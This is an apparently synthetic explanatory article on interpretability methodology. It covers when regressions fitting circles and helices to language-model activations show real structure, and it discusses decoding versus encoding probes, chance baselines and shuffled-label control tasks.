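# When a good fit shows that a shape is represented: probe expressivity and control tasks for fitting lines, circles and helices to neural activations

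## Activations, known values and fitted shapes

A large language model turns text into lists of numbers and transforms them layer by layer until it can assign a probability to every possible next word. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what the intermediate lists, called activations, represent. Much of their work assumes that a concept corresponds to one direction, and that the further an activation extends along that direction, the more of the concept is present. A single direction doesn't easily describe some quantities. Sunday is next to both Saturday and Monday, and the number 42 has a size, a last digit and a parity all at once. Researchers have therefore looked for circles and helices as well as lines, usually by regression. They take inputs with known values, such as weekdays or numbers, and fit an equation that links the activations to the coordinates of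 the supposed shape.

Such fits often succeed, but success is hard to interpret because each list has thousands of numbers, while a weekday takes only seven values. A probe is a simple model that predicts a property of the input from a network's internal numbers. Its expressivity is the range of patterns it can fit, regardless of what the network represents.

### The residual stream

The language models in question are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or fragments of words), gives each token a starting vector, its embedding, and sends the vectors through a stack of layers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, use the name residual stream for the running vector at each token position. At any depth it is the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language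 Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, write the step at layer l as

h(l) = h(l−1) + a(l) + m(l),

where a(l) is the output of the attention part of the layer, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and m(l) is the output of a small feed-forward network that works on one position at a time. An activation is the vector that the stream holds at one layer and one position. Its number of dimensions, d, runs from hundreds in small models to tens of thousands in large ones. GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, three open models on which much of the research on numbers rests, all have d = 4,096.

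The individual coordinates of the residual stream are not special. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole space, together with every matrix that connects to it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. A circle of weekdays could therefore lie in any plane of a 4,096-dimensional space, not just the plane of two coordinates such as 17 and 18, and regression is the tool for finding that plane.

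### From inputs to centroids

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, ran the names of 37,539 historical figures through the Llama-2 models and saved the residual stream at the last token of each name. This gives a table for every layer, with one row per name and d columns. Each row is paired with a known value, in this case the year the person died.

In that example, nearly every input has its own known values, but other designs repeat a few values many times. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, combined seven weekdays with seven durations to make 49 prompts such as "Two days from Monday is", so they had only seven values of the weekday. Kantamneni and Tegmark used all 10,000 sums a + b with both numbers between 0 and 99, which gave them 100 values of a. The number of distinct values,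 n, matters more for judging a fit than the number of inputs, because another prompt about Monday adds a row to the table but no new point to the shape.

The mean activation over all inputs that share a value v is the centroid of that value:

μ(v) = (1/N(v)) Σ x, summed over the N(v) inputs whose value is v.

Averaging cancels much of what varies among inputs with the same value, such as the second number in a sum, but it keeps anything that correlates with the value. If most people in a dataset who died in the fourth century BC have Greek names, the centroids for those years reflect Greek spelling as well as the date. Small groups also give noisy estimates. In *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, a study of arithmetic in the three open models, Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026) drop any value with fewer than 30 correctly answered problems.

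Researchers often use principal component analysis (PCA) to examine centroids. PCA finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most, then the perpendicular direction that captures most of the remaining variation, and so on. Keeping only the first few of these directions, called principal components, lets researchers plot the centroids in two or three dimensions or run a regression on fewer coordinates.

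### Shapes as lists of functions

A shape, for the purpose of fitting, is a fixed list of m functions of the value, φ(v) = (φ₁(v), …, φₘ(v)). Five lists cover most of what the literature fits:

| Shape | Functions of the value v | m |
|---|---|---|
| Line | v | 1 |
| Circle of period T | cos(2πv/T), sin(2πv/T) | 2 |
| Single helix | v, cos(2πv/T), sin(2πv/T) | 3 |
| Generalised helix with periods T₁, …, Tₖ | v, and cos(2πv/Tⱼ), sin(2πv/Tⱼ) for j = 1, …, k | 2k + 1 |
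| Circle with harmonics up to H | cos(2πjv/T), sin(2πjv/T) for j = 1, …, H | 2H |

Each fit also includes a constant, which lets the shape lie away from the origin. With Monday as 0, Tuesday as 1 and T = 7, Tuesday has the circle coordinates (0.62, 0.78). The generalised helix of Kantamneni and Tegmark has periods 2, 5, 10 and 100, so the number 42 has nine coordinates: 42 itself, then (1, 0), (−0.81, 0.59), (0.31, 0.95) and (−0.88, 0.48). The number 52 has the same pairs for periods 2, 5 and 10, and differs from 42 only in the linear term and the pair for period 100. The sine of period 2 is zero at every whole number, so it contributes nothing to the fit.

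A harmonic is a sine and cosine pair whose frequency is a whole multiple of a base frequency, so the second harmonic goes round twice while the base circle goes round once. The periodic part of the number helix has periods of 100, 10, 5 and 2, which correspond to the 1st, 10th, 20th and 50th harmonics of a circle of period 100.

The regression fits the activations with a linear map of the list, which can rotate, stretch or flatten the shape. "Circle" in this literature therefore includes ellipses, even long thin ones. A single helix becomes a circle when its linear term has zero weight, and a line when its sine and cosine have zero weight, so a helix can never fit worse than either on the data used for fitting.

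Researchers have reported such shapes for several quantities. Engels and colleagues found the weekdays in order around a circle, although *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) concludes that the seven points behave as separate states rather than stops on a continuous ring. The months form a similar circle, but it looks distorted when *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025) plots a third principal component. Kantamneni and Tegmark report the generalised helix for numbers in all three open models. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) reports a twisting curve for the count of characters since the last line break in Claude 3.5 Haiku, and *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) reports a helix-like curve for the same count in Llama 3.1 8B. The years of the twentieth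 century lie along a bending curve in GPT-2 small, where Modell and colleagues measured a rank correlation above 0.99 between position on the curve and date.

### Decoding regression and encoding regression

One can fit the equation in either direction, and the names for the two directions come from neuroscience. In *Encoding and Decoding Models in Cognitive Electrophysiology*, Holdgraf and colleagues describe decoding models, which predict features of a stimulus from brain activity, and encoding models, which predict brain activity from those features. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) applies both terms to artificial networks, where probes are decoding models.

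A decoding regression predicts the shape's coordinates from the activations. It chooses a matrix P with m rows and d columns, and a constant vector b, to minimise

Σᵢ ‖φ(vᵢ) − P xᵢ − b‖².

Each coordinate of the shape has its own row of d free weights. In *Convergent Evolution* (2026), Fu, Zhou and colleagues use a "circular probe", a map with d × 2 weights followed by a rescaling onto the unit circle. At d = 4,096, the probe has 8,192 weights for one circle. Engels and colleagues first reduced the activations to five principal components to avoid overfitting, so their probe had only ten weights.

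An encoding regression predicts the activations from the shape's functions. It chooses a matrix W with d rows and m columns, and a constant vector c, to minimise

Σᵢ ‖xᵢ − W φ(vᵢ) − c‖².

In this direction, every dimension of the activation has m free weights. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted their helix this way after reducing the activations to 100 principal components, so their matrix had 100 × 9 = 900 entries. That total overstates the freedom of the fit, because each of the 100 dimensions is a separate regression, with nine weights and a constant fitted to the activations at 100 values of a.

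The useful count is therefore the number of free weights behind each predicted coordinate, set against the number of distinct values (the constant adds one in every row):

| Fit | Free weights per predicted coordinate | Distinct values |
|---|---|---|
| Weekday circle, decoding from all 4,096 dimensions | 4,096 | 7 |
| Weekday circle, decoding from 5 principal components | 5 | 7 |
| Weekday circle, encoding | 2 | 7 |
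| Number helix, decoding from all 4,096 dimensions | 4,096 | 100 |
| Number helix, encoding | 9 | 100 |

Encoding and decoding regressions also differ when several inputs share the same known value. An encoding regression on all inputs gives the same W as one on the centroids, if each centroid is weighted by its number of inputs. For decoding, the two fits generally give different weights, because the best weights also depend on how activations scatter around each centroid.

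In *Interpreting Encoding and Decoding Models* (2018), the neuroscientists Kriegeskorte and Douglas argue that encoding models constrain theory more strongly than decoding models do, because they make predictions about the whole representation, while a decoder needs only some information about the quantity to be readable from it. Modell combines the two approaches in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026), without fixing a shape in advance. His method first searches for functions of the value that a linear function of the activation predicts well, then regresses the activations on those functions to find the directions that carry them.

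### R² on fitted and on held-out data

The usual score for either regression is R², the share of variance that the fit explains:

R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²,

where y is the true number, ŷ the prediction and ȳ the mean. When there are several coordinates, both sums usually run over all of them. On the data that supplied the weights, ordinary least squares with a constant always gives an R² between 0 and 1, and extra weights can only raise it or leave it unchanged. This makes R² on fitted data a poor guide whenever weights are plentiful.

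For a held-out R², one fits the weights on some of the inputs and computes the score on others. A value of 1 still means perfect prediction and 0 means no better than predicting the mean, but the score can now be negative, with no lower limit, when the predictions are worse than the mean. The definition needs stating because formulas that agree on fitted data can give different values on new data, as *Generalizability of polygenic prediction models* explains for genetic prediction. Some researchers also use the name R² for the squared correlation between true and predicted values. Suppose the true values are 10, 20 and 30 and a probe predicts 40, 50 and 60. The squared correlation is 1, but by the formula above, with the mean of the three true values as the baseline, R² is 1 − 2,700/200 = −12.5. The choice of baseline can also vary. *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains*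 (Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues, 2026) uses the mean of the training data, which is available during fitting, instead of the test mean.

An encoding R² depends heavily on whether it is computed on single activations or on centroids, because a single activation reflects much besides the value under study. If differences between values account for a tenth of the variance across inputs, no function of the value can have an R² above 0.1 on the single activations used for the fit, while the same shape might reach 1 on the centroids. A shape can therefore be present even when the encoding R² on single activations is low.

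### What a good fit may mean

A regression can fit well because the activations are arranged in the shape, or because the regression has enough freedom to produce the shape from any arrangement. Gurnee and Tegmark raised the second possibility about their own result, a linear probe that predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of Llama-2 70B with a held-out R² of 0.91. Suppose the model had no map, only a separate direction for each country that indicates whether a place is in it. A probe could then give France's direction a weight equal to France's latitude, do the same for every other country, and place each town at the centre of its country. The predictions would look like a world map, but the geography would come entirely from the probe's training labels.

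A convincing map or circle tends to carry several conclusions with it. Kumar and colleagues separate four:

1. The value can be decoded: some function of the activations gives it, on inputs that the fit did not use.
2. The centroids form this shape, and not merely some arrangement from which a regression can read the shape's coordinates.
3. The shape belongs to this quantity and not to a related one. In 23 × 17 = 391 the product of the last digits, 3 × 7 = 21, already fixes the final 1, so a circle for the last digit of the answer may be a by-product of how the model represents 21.
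4. The model uses the shape, so that changing the activation along the shape's directions changes the output.

Any of these claims can fail even when the ones before it hold. Gurnee and colleagues predicted the character count with a linear probe at an R² of 0.985, but the centroids follow a twisting curve, so for a line, the first claim held and the second failed. Kumar and colleagues tested all four claims on the same activations, in addition and multiplication problems. They reached a verdict on the third claim in 1,330 cases, each a combination of model, task, layer, quantity and preprocessing, and only 46 of those passed all four tests. They consider that count conservative because a case had to clear a fixed threshold at every stage.

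## Why a wide activation space can decode almost any target

A decoding regression has 4,096 weights per coordinate and only seven weekdays to match, so it can nearly always find an exact fit, whatever the model represents.

### Exact fits for any target

Take n activation vectors x₁, …, xₙ in d dimensions, one per value, and assign any target number yᵢ to each. For n up to d + 1, the vectors are in general position if none of them lies on the line, plane or higher-dimensional flat through the others. Then some weights w and a constant b satisfy w·xᵢ + b = yᵢ for every i.

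1. Subtract the last equation from each of the others. The constant drops out, which leaves n − 1 equations of the form w·(xᵢ − xₙ) = yᵢ − yₙ.
2. General position makes the n − 1 difference vectors linearly independent, so no difference is a combination of the others. A system of n − 1 independent linear equations in d unknowns has a solution for any right-hand sides, as long as n − 1 ≤ d.
3. Set b = yₙ − w·xₙ. The last equation now holds, and therefore so do all the others.

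For example, suppose the activations are (1, 1), (3, 1) and (2, 4), and the targets are arbitrary values 0, 10 and −4. Subtracting the first point's equation from the other two gives 2w₁ = 10 and w₁ + 3w₂ = −4, so w = (5, −3) and b = −2 fit all three targets exactly. These values predict 12 for a fourth point at (4, 2). If its target were anything else, no w and b would fit all four points exactly.

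Vectors drawn from any continuous distribution are in general position with probability one, and real centroids seldom satisfy an exact linear relation even when they lie close to a plane. If seven weekday centroids formed a near-perfect circle with tiny deviations in other directions, an unrestricted regression could still use those deviations to fit a different target. It would need enormous weights to do so, which is why a ridge penalty on large weights changes the outcome.

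For the numbers 0 to 99 in a model with d = 4,096, the regression has 99 equations and 4,096 unknowns. It can fit each number's size, its coordinates on a helix, the count of letters in its English name, or a random telephone number without error. An exact fit is no longer guaranteed beyond 4,097 values. Below that limit the weights aren't unique. In this example, 4,096 − 99 = 3,997 independent directions are perpendicular to all 99 differences, and adding any of them to the weights leaves the fitted predictions unchanged. The activation of a new number usually has a component along some of these directions, so the fitted data don't determine the probe's prediction for it. By convention, software typically returns the smallest weights that fit.

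Yes-or-no targets are easier still, because the probe only has to put each point on the correct side of a boundary. Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, counted how many of the 2ⁿ ways of splitting n points into two classes a linear boundary can achieve. With D free weights, including the constant, the number is

C(n, D) = 2 × [(n−1 choose 0) + (n−1 choose 1) + … + (n−1 choose D−1)].

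Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, gives a short proof that adds one point at a time. Every split of the old points extends to at least one split of the new set. It extends to two if some boundary for the old points can pass exactly through the new one, since a slight shift then puts the new point on either side. Forcing the boundary through a point removes one free weight, so C(n + 1, D) = C(n, D) + C(n, D − 1), and the formula follows. For four points in a plane, D = 3, and a line can produce 14 of the 16 splits. If the points are the corners of a square, the other two splits pair diagonal corners.

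When n is no larger than D, the formula gives all 2ⁿ splits. When n = 2D, it gives exactly half of them. A probe on 4,096 dimensions therefore has a 50% chance of perfectly separating 8,194 inputs with labels assigned by fair coin flips. Cover also showed that the training points never determine the class of a new point until they outnumber the dimensions. For any split of 100 points in 4,096 dimensions, one perfect boundary puts the new point in the first class and another puts it in the second.

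Jalal-Kamali (2026), in *From Behavior to Mechanism*, trained a probe on Llama 3.3 70B to predict whether the model would ask a clarifying question instead of answering. He notes that with 100 prompts and 8,192 dimensions, such a probe fits its training data perfectly whether or not any signal exists, so he reported accuracy only on prompts outside the training set.

### Seven weekdays in 360 orders

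A circle needs two coordinates for each day, and the argument applies to each coordinate separately. Seven points in general position need only six dimensions for an exact fit, so 4,096 are far more than enough.

There are 7! = 5,040 ways to assign the days of the week to seven equally spaced points on a circle. Rotating the circle by a seventh of a turn, or reflecting it, leaves each day with the same neighbours, so each order accounts for 7 × 2 = 14 assignments and there are 5,040/14 = 360 distinct orders. A probe can read any of them from the same seven centroids with a fitted R² of 1, including calendar order and alphabetical order (Friday, Monday, Saturday, Sunday, Thursday, Tuesday, Wednesday). In both cases, a plot of the probe's output shows seven evenly spaced points on a perfect circle.

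Reducing the number of dimensions helps less than one might expect with only seven values. Engels and colleagues kept five principal components, which with the constant gives six free weights per coordinate, and seven would guarantee an exact fit. Averaged over all possible assignments of the days, a probe on five dimensions still reaches a fitted R² of 5/6, or 0.83, on seven centroids. This is because seven targets can vary in six independent directions once their mean is removed, and the probe can match five of them.

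### Many prompts, few values

Whether collecting more data helps a regression depends on how the rows are arranged. Seven weekdays can appear in thousands of prompts, but even thousands of rows may not be enough.

The activation for prompt i is its centroid plus a remainder, xᵢ = μ(vᵢ) + eᵢ. A probe that fits the seven centroids exactly misses the target for prompt i by w·eᵢ. If the activations cluster tightly around their centroids, this error is small for every prompt, however many there are. Adding prompts then only adds near-copies of the seven points the regression already fits.

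The clusters don't have to be very tight. Suppose the centroids are pure noise with variance s² in every dimension, and the prompts scatter around them with variance σ² in every dimension. The smallest weights that fit the centroids have a squared length of about n·Var(y)/(d·s²), so across prompts

R² ≈ 1 − (n/d) × (σ²/s²).

For seven weekdays in 4,096 dimensions, scatter as large as the spread of the centroids lowers R² only to 0.998, and scatter with ten times that variance lowers it to 0.98. The loss is small because the probe reads a single direction, and in a wide space very little of the scatter falls along it. Real activations scatter unevenly, so the loss will be greater if the scatter lies along directions the probe relies on.

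New prompts about the same seven days fall into the same clusters as the training prompts, so a probe fitted to a meaningless order of the days can still reach an R² near 1 on unseen prompts. The sample size for judging the shape is seven, the number of days, however many prompts are tested.

Kantamneni and Tegmark's addition experiment contains an extreme case of repeated activations. Their prompts put a before b, and the models process tokens from left to right, so the activation at the token for a cannot depend on b. At that position, their 10,000 sums yield only 100 different vectors, each repeated 100 times. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) puts every input in eight prompt templates and splits training and test data by input instead of by row, so the probe never trains on a test input in any wording.

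### What an encoding regression explains by chance

An encoding regression has far less room to invent a shape, because its weights per dimension don't multiply as d grows.

On isotropic noise, a shape captures on average p/(n − 1) of the variance, where n is the number of centroids and p is the number of the shape's functions that are non-constant and linearly independent. Each dimension of the activation has one value per centroid, and after the mean is subtracted, these n values can vary in n − 1 independent directions. The shape's functions span p of those directions, and the noise has the same variance in every direction. This is a standard result of regression theory, and it holds for any choice of functions.

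For the number helix with periods 2, 5, 10 and 100, p is 8 rather than 9, because the sine of period 2 is zero at every integer. With n = 100, the expected share is 8/99, or about 0.08. The share in a single dimension has a standard deviation of about 0.04, but when pooled over 4,096 independent dimensions, it almost always lies between 0.079 and 0.083.

The baseline is much less forgiving when there are few values:

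| Shape | Distinct values n | Functions p | Average R² on noise, p/(n − 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line through the numbers 0 to 99 | 100 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Helix with periods 2, 5, 10 and 100 | 100 | 8 | 0.08 |
| Circle of months | 12 | 2 | 0.18 |
| Circle of weekdays | 7 | 2 | 0.33 |
| Circle of weekdays with harmonics up to 3 | 7 | 6 | 1 |

An encoding R² of 0.3 would be high for the number helix but meaningless for the weekday circle. With three harmonics, the weekday shape has as many functions as there are directions to explain, so the encoding regression is as uninformative as the decoding one. The p/(n − 1) baseline also assumes that the activations for different values are unrelated. In language models, neighbouring numbers tend to have similar activations, so slowly varying functions explain much more than this baseline even without a helix.

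The same formula applies to decoding, with the d activation dimensions replacing the functions. When d is at least n − 1, the fitted R² is 1. For Gurnee and Tegmark's 37,539 historical figures and a model with 4,096 dimensions, the formula gives 4,096/37,538, or about 0.11. Interpolation therefore cannot explain a high score on that dataset, although other explanations remain.

### Random features that carry real information

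A wide, untrained network computes many random functions of its input, and a weighted sum of enough of them can approximate almost any smooth function of that input. A linear probe computes such a sum, so it can accurately decode a quantity, even on new inputs, from a network that has learned nothing about it.

Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) demonstrate this with a simulation in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* Each input is a point in a square, and a small network turns a random transformation of the point into features. With random weights and about 100 features, a decoding regression recovers the two coordinates with an R² close to 1. The encoding regression, which they call reverse predictivity, levels off near 0.2 because the random features bend the square in many directions that the decoding probe does not use. When they train the network to output the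 coordinates, the encoding R² is 0.99 with a penalty on large weights and 0.78 without it. The decoding R² is 1.000 in both cases, so it does not reveal this difference.

If the activations are a linear function of the quantities plus an uncorrelated remainder, the encoding R² is the linear function's share of the total variance. A decoding regression can fit well even when this share is small, because it needs only some combination of dimensions in which the remainder cancels, however little of the variance that combination carries.

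Kutluozen and colleagues found the same divergence, in a milder form, in DINOv3, a trained image model with 768 dimensions. They used rendered artificial scenes to measure how well its features reflect the positions of people and animals. Decoding gave an R² of 0.88 for the trained model and, with a well-chosen ridge penalty, 0.66 for the same network with random weights. Encoding gave a much larger relative gap, with an R² of 0.18 for the trained model and 0.02 for the random network.

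An encoding R² of 0.18 should be judged against the highest value it could reach. A linear image of r quantities occupies at most r dimensions, so it cannot explain more variance than the first r principal components do. In one of the two drawing styles, this ceiling was 0.61 for the 12 positions. The trained model reached 0.21, about 35% of the ceiling, and the random network reached 5% of it. For a fitted shape, r is the number of independent functions in the fit. The number helix has eight, so its ceiling is the variance explained by the first eight principal components.

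In *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026) fed the language model Qwen3 1.7B sequences from a hidden Markov model, a random process with a hidden state, and tried to decode the ideal estimate of that state from the model's 2,048-dimensional activations. With nine principal components, the probe did well on new sequences only in the early and late layers. With 243, it was nearly perfect from layer 1 onward. The information was present in almost every layer, but the layers where it appeared to be depended on how many dimensions the probe received.

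### How noise lands on a perfect helix

A plot based on an encoding fit can show an almost perfect helix even when the activations are pure noise and the encoding R² is low. A common way to draw such a plot is to fit the shape, take the subspace that the fitted directions span, and project the activations onto it.

Suppose each of the seven weekdays has an activation of length 1 along its own axis, so that Monday is (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0), Tuesday is (0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0), and so on. Every day is equally far from every other, so these activations contain no circular order. If we assign day v the angle θ(v) = 2πv/7 and fit a circle by encoding regression, the fitted cosine direction has the entry (2/7)·cos θ(v) on the axis of day v, and the sine direction has (2/7)·sin θ(v). The encoding R² is 2/6, which equals the noise baseline.

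To find a day's position in the fitted plane, one multiplies its activation by the pseudo-inverse of W, the matrix with the two fitted directions as columns:

W⁺ = (WᵀW)⁻¹Wᵀ.

This gives the combination of the two directions closest to the activation. The directions are perpendicular and both have squared length 2/7, so (WᵀW)⁻¹ multiplies by 7/2. For Tuesday, Wᵀx is 2/7 times (cos θ, sin θ), and multiplying by 7/2 gives (0.62, 0.78), Tuesday's exact place on the circle. The other days also land exactly on their places, and would for any of the other 359 orders. An eighth activation, on an axis of its own, lands at (0, 0).

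The fitted directions are sums of the days' activations, each weighted in proportion to that day's coordinates on the circle. Tuesday's activation is perpendicular to the other days' activations, so projecting it onto these directions leaves only Tuesday's own term and returns the coordinates that the regression put there.

Noise in a wide space behaves almost like this. Let x(v) be n independent noise vectors with variance σ² in each of d dimensions. These vectors are the rows of a matrix X, and the shape's p functions φ(v) are the rows of a matrix Φ. We subtract the means from both so that the constant drops out. The derivation has four steps.

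1. The encoding regression gives W = XᵀΦ(ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹.
2. The dot product of a noise vector with itself is about dσ². Between two different vectors it is typically about √d·σ², which is 64 times smaller when d = 4,096. Subtracting the means makes no difference here, because the columns of Φ sum to zero, and one may treat XXᵀ as dσ² times the identity matrix.
3. Substituting this gives WᵀW ≈ dσ²(ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ and Wᵀx(v) ≈ dσ²(ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹φ(v).
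4. In the product (WᵀW)⁻¹Wᵀx(v) the factors dσ² and (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ cancel, which leaves W⁺x(v) ≈ φ(v).

Every fitted point lands close to its place on the shape, for any list of functions and any order of the values. When the calculation includes the small dot products, the projected points match the ideal coordinates with an R² of about 1 − (n − 1 − p)/d. For the number helix in 4,096 dimensions, that is 1 − 91/4,096, or 0.98. On a circle of radius 1 with a period of 5, 10 or 100, each coordinate is off by about 0.1. The helix explains only 8% of the variance of these activations, but the plot doesn't show this because the projection discards the other 92%.

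A vector left out of the fit has small dot products with the fitted vectors. Its coordinates on each of those circles are therefore typically about √(n/2d), or 0.11, so it falls near the centre of the ring of fitted points.

Reducing the activations to 100 principal components, as Kantamneni and Tegmark did, doesn't stop a probe from decoding almost any target. After centring, 100 vectors span at most 99 dimensions, so 100 components preserve all their lengths and angles. Noise vectors that were nearly orthogonal in 4,096 dimensions stay nearly orthogonal after the reduction.

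### Reading a plot of fitted points

Statisticians have studied the general form of this problem as projection pursuit, the search for low-dimensional projections of data that reveal structure. *Quantitative asymptotics of graphical projection pursuit* (2008) explains that when data vectors are nearly orthogonal and of similar length, most one-dimensional projections look like a bell curve, whatever structure the data has. A search, however, can find the exceptions. *Projection pursuit in high dimensions* (Bickel, Kur and Nadler, 2018) proves that when dimensions vastly outnumber data points, even pure Gaussian noise has projections that approximate any distribution. When data points vastly outnumber dimensions, every projection of such noise looks Gaussian. A circle of weekdays is therefore unremarkable in a plane that a regression chose using the weekday labels, although it would be surprising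 in a random plane.

A clean plot of fitted points shows that the activations for different values are distinct enough for a regression to tell them apart. If a model gave 42 and 52 the same activation, the two numbers would land on the same spot. The plot cannot show that the values have the plotted order or spacing in the full space, because noise produces the same picture. It also cannot show that the shape accounts for much of the activations, which requires comparing the encoding R² with its chance baseline.

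Kantamneni and Tegmark published plots of both kinds for GPT-J. In the better-known one, the numbers 0 to 99 form neat circles in a subspace fitted to those same numbers, but 100 noise vectors would also form neat circles in a subspace fitted to them. For the other, they left out every number ending in 3, fitted a helix of period 100 to the rest, and projected the left-out numbers onto it. These landed in roughly the right places, with 93 between 89 and 95, whereas unrelated noise vectors would have gathered around the centre.

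## Control tasks with shuffled labels, and selectivity

Running the same fit on randomly assigned targets shows how high the probe can score without relying on how the network arranges the values. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, introduced this check for probes that classify words and called the random version a control task.

### Random parts of speech

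Hewitt and Liang studied ELMo, a 2018 language model built from two layers of recurrent networks. They trained probes to predict the part of speech of each word in a hand-labelled corpus with 45 possible tags. For the control task, they gave each distinct word a random tag and used that tag wherever the word occurred. If "dog" was given the preposition tag, for example, it was labelled a preposition in every sentence. They drew tags in proportion to their frequency in the corpus, so guessing common tags is about equally accurate in both tasks.

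A probe can learn the rule and apply it to new sentences because the rule is consistent. Grammar doesn't help, since the rule is also arbitrary, so the probe has to recognise each word and memorise its tag. The best possible control score is therefore the share of test words that also appeared in training, plus any correct guesses on the rest.

Selectivity is the score on the real task minus the score on the control task. A linear probe reached 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer reached 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. The two probes do about equally well on the real task, but the second can memorise nearly any assignment of tags to words. On a harder task, finding the word on which each word grammatically depends, the hidden-layer probe did slightly better on the control (93.0%) than on the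 real task (92.3%). Hewitt and Liang raised selectivity by limiting the probes' capacity in certain ways, often with little loss of accuracy.

The two probes also made different mistakes. The more flexible one often tagged singular names ending in s, such as "Systems" in a company's name, as plurals. Hewitt and Liang suspect that it combined two cues, the plural-looking ending and the word's status as a name, which the linear probe was less able to do.

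Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. These are their part-of-speech results for ELMo's two layers and for an untrained network on top of ELMo's word embeddings:

| Representation | Linear probe: accuracy | Linear probe: selectivity | One hidden layer: accuracy | One hidden layer: selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 96.3 | 20.6 | 97.1 | 1.6 |
| ELMo layer 1 | 97.2 | 26.0 | 97.3 | 4.5 |
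| ELMo layer 2 | 96.6 | 31.4 | 97.0 | 8.8 |

Layer 1 gives higher accuracy, but layer 2 gives higher selectivity. Hewitt and Liang attribute this to word identity, which is easier to read from layer 1 and is itself a strong clue to part of speech. From layer 1 to layer 2, the linear probe's control accuracy falls by 6.0 points while its real accuracy falls by only 0.6, so the reversal comes almost entirely from the control task. The reversal is good evidence that word identity is harder to read from layer 2, but weaker evidence that layer 2 represents grammar better.

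### From words to values

To adapt a control task to a shape, we replace the word with the value, the tag with the shape's coordinates, and accuracy with R². A control task for the weekday circle randomly assigns the seven days to the circle's seven points, one day per point, and all prompts about Monday share Monday's new point. Shuffling the existing points, rather than drawing a point for each day independently, keeps the variance of the targets the same, so the R² values for the real and control tasks are comparable.

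A difference between two R² values can hide a large difference in error. Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021), in *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, used a ratio for their regressions instead:

error reduction = 1 − (task error / control error).

The error-reduction score is 1 for a perfect probe, 0 for a probe that does no better than on shuffled targets, and negative for one that does worse. The researchers trained probes to predict the location and population of 3,527 cities and 249 countries and territories from several language models' representations of their names. For the control, they shuffled the targets ten times and averaged the errors. For city locations, a linear probe on the large version of BERT scored 0.555, so its average error in kilometres was a little under half that of the control. The same probe on GPT-2 scored 0.364. The models' average errors were still generally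 between 2,500 and 5,000 kilometres.

When the error is the mean squared error, the score follows directly from the two R² values:

error reduction = (R² − R²control) / (1 − R²control).

If the control has an R² of 0, error reduction equals the ordinary R². If the control is worse than predicting the mean, error reduction overstates the probe's performance. For example, if the real task has an R² of 0 and the control has an R² of −1, the error reduction is 0.5, although the probe has learned nothing useful. Something similar happened when Liétard and colleagues used a linear probe to predict the populations of countries. Of the six models, GPT-2 had the largest error on the real task but also the highest error reduction, 0.372, because its control error was unusually high. Error reduction is therefore best read alongside both errors.

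### Three ways to shuffle

"Shuffled labels" can mean several things, and the controls answer different questions:

| Shuffle | What stays fixed | What a better score on the real targets suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Row-level: every prompt gets a label at random | The overall mix of labels | The activations carry some information about the label |
| Value-level: every value gets a label at random, which all its prompts share | The grouping of prompts by value | The real order or spacing of the values is easier to fit than an arbitrary one |
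| Within-group: labels move only among prompts or values that share a nuisance property | The link between the nuisance and the label | The activations carry information about the label beyond the nuisance |

Only the value-level shuffle follows Hewitt and Liang's design. They contrast their control with earlier experiments that gave every example its own random label, so a probe had no rule to learn and apply to new examples.

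#### Value-level shuffles and the weekday circle

Even the value-level shuffle can miss a real circle. Suppose a model with 4,096 dimensions places the seven days of the week in calendar order on a circle that accounts for half of the variance between their centroids. The other half is noise with variance s² in every dimension, and individual prompts scatter around their centroids with the same variance. We train a decoding regression on some prompts and test it on new prompts about the same seven days.

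Since the probe fits the centroids exactly in any order, its error on new prompts is proportional to the squared length of its weights. In this example, the calendar order needs a quarter of the squared length that an order unrelated to the circle needs, because the real circle spreads the centroids out along the directions the probe reads. A shuffled order overlaps with the calendar circle by one third on average, so it needs 1/3 × 1/4 + 2/3 × 1 = 3/4. The error for an unrelated order is about 7/4,096, or 0.0017, which gives the figures in the first row below:

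| Fit | R², calendar order | R², average shuffled order | Selectivity | Error reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding from all 4,096 dimensions, new prompts | 0.9996 | 0.9987 | 0.001 | 0.67 |
| Decoding from the first two principal components, new prompts | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Encoding, on the centroids | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.50 |

When the probe can use all dimensions, selectivity is almost zero even though the circle is real and large. Low selectivity therefore means that the probe could have fitted any order, and leaves open whether the calendar order is special. The error reduction is much larger than the selectivity, but it compares two tiny errors. The scatter in real activations is uneven and could easily lie along the directions that one order relies on.

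The same control is far more informative for the other two fits, because the probe has less freedom in them. For an encoding regression on equally weighted centroids, the average R² over all shuffles exactly equals the noise baseline p/(n − 1), or 2/6 for the weekday circle, whatever the activations look like. Individual shuffles vary around this average, and some are close to the real order. If the activations form a perfect circle, a shuffle that only swaps two neighbouring days still has an R² of 0.81.

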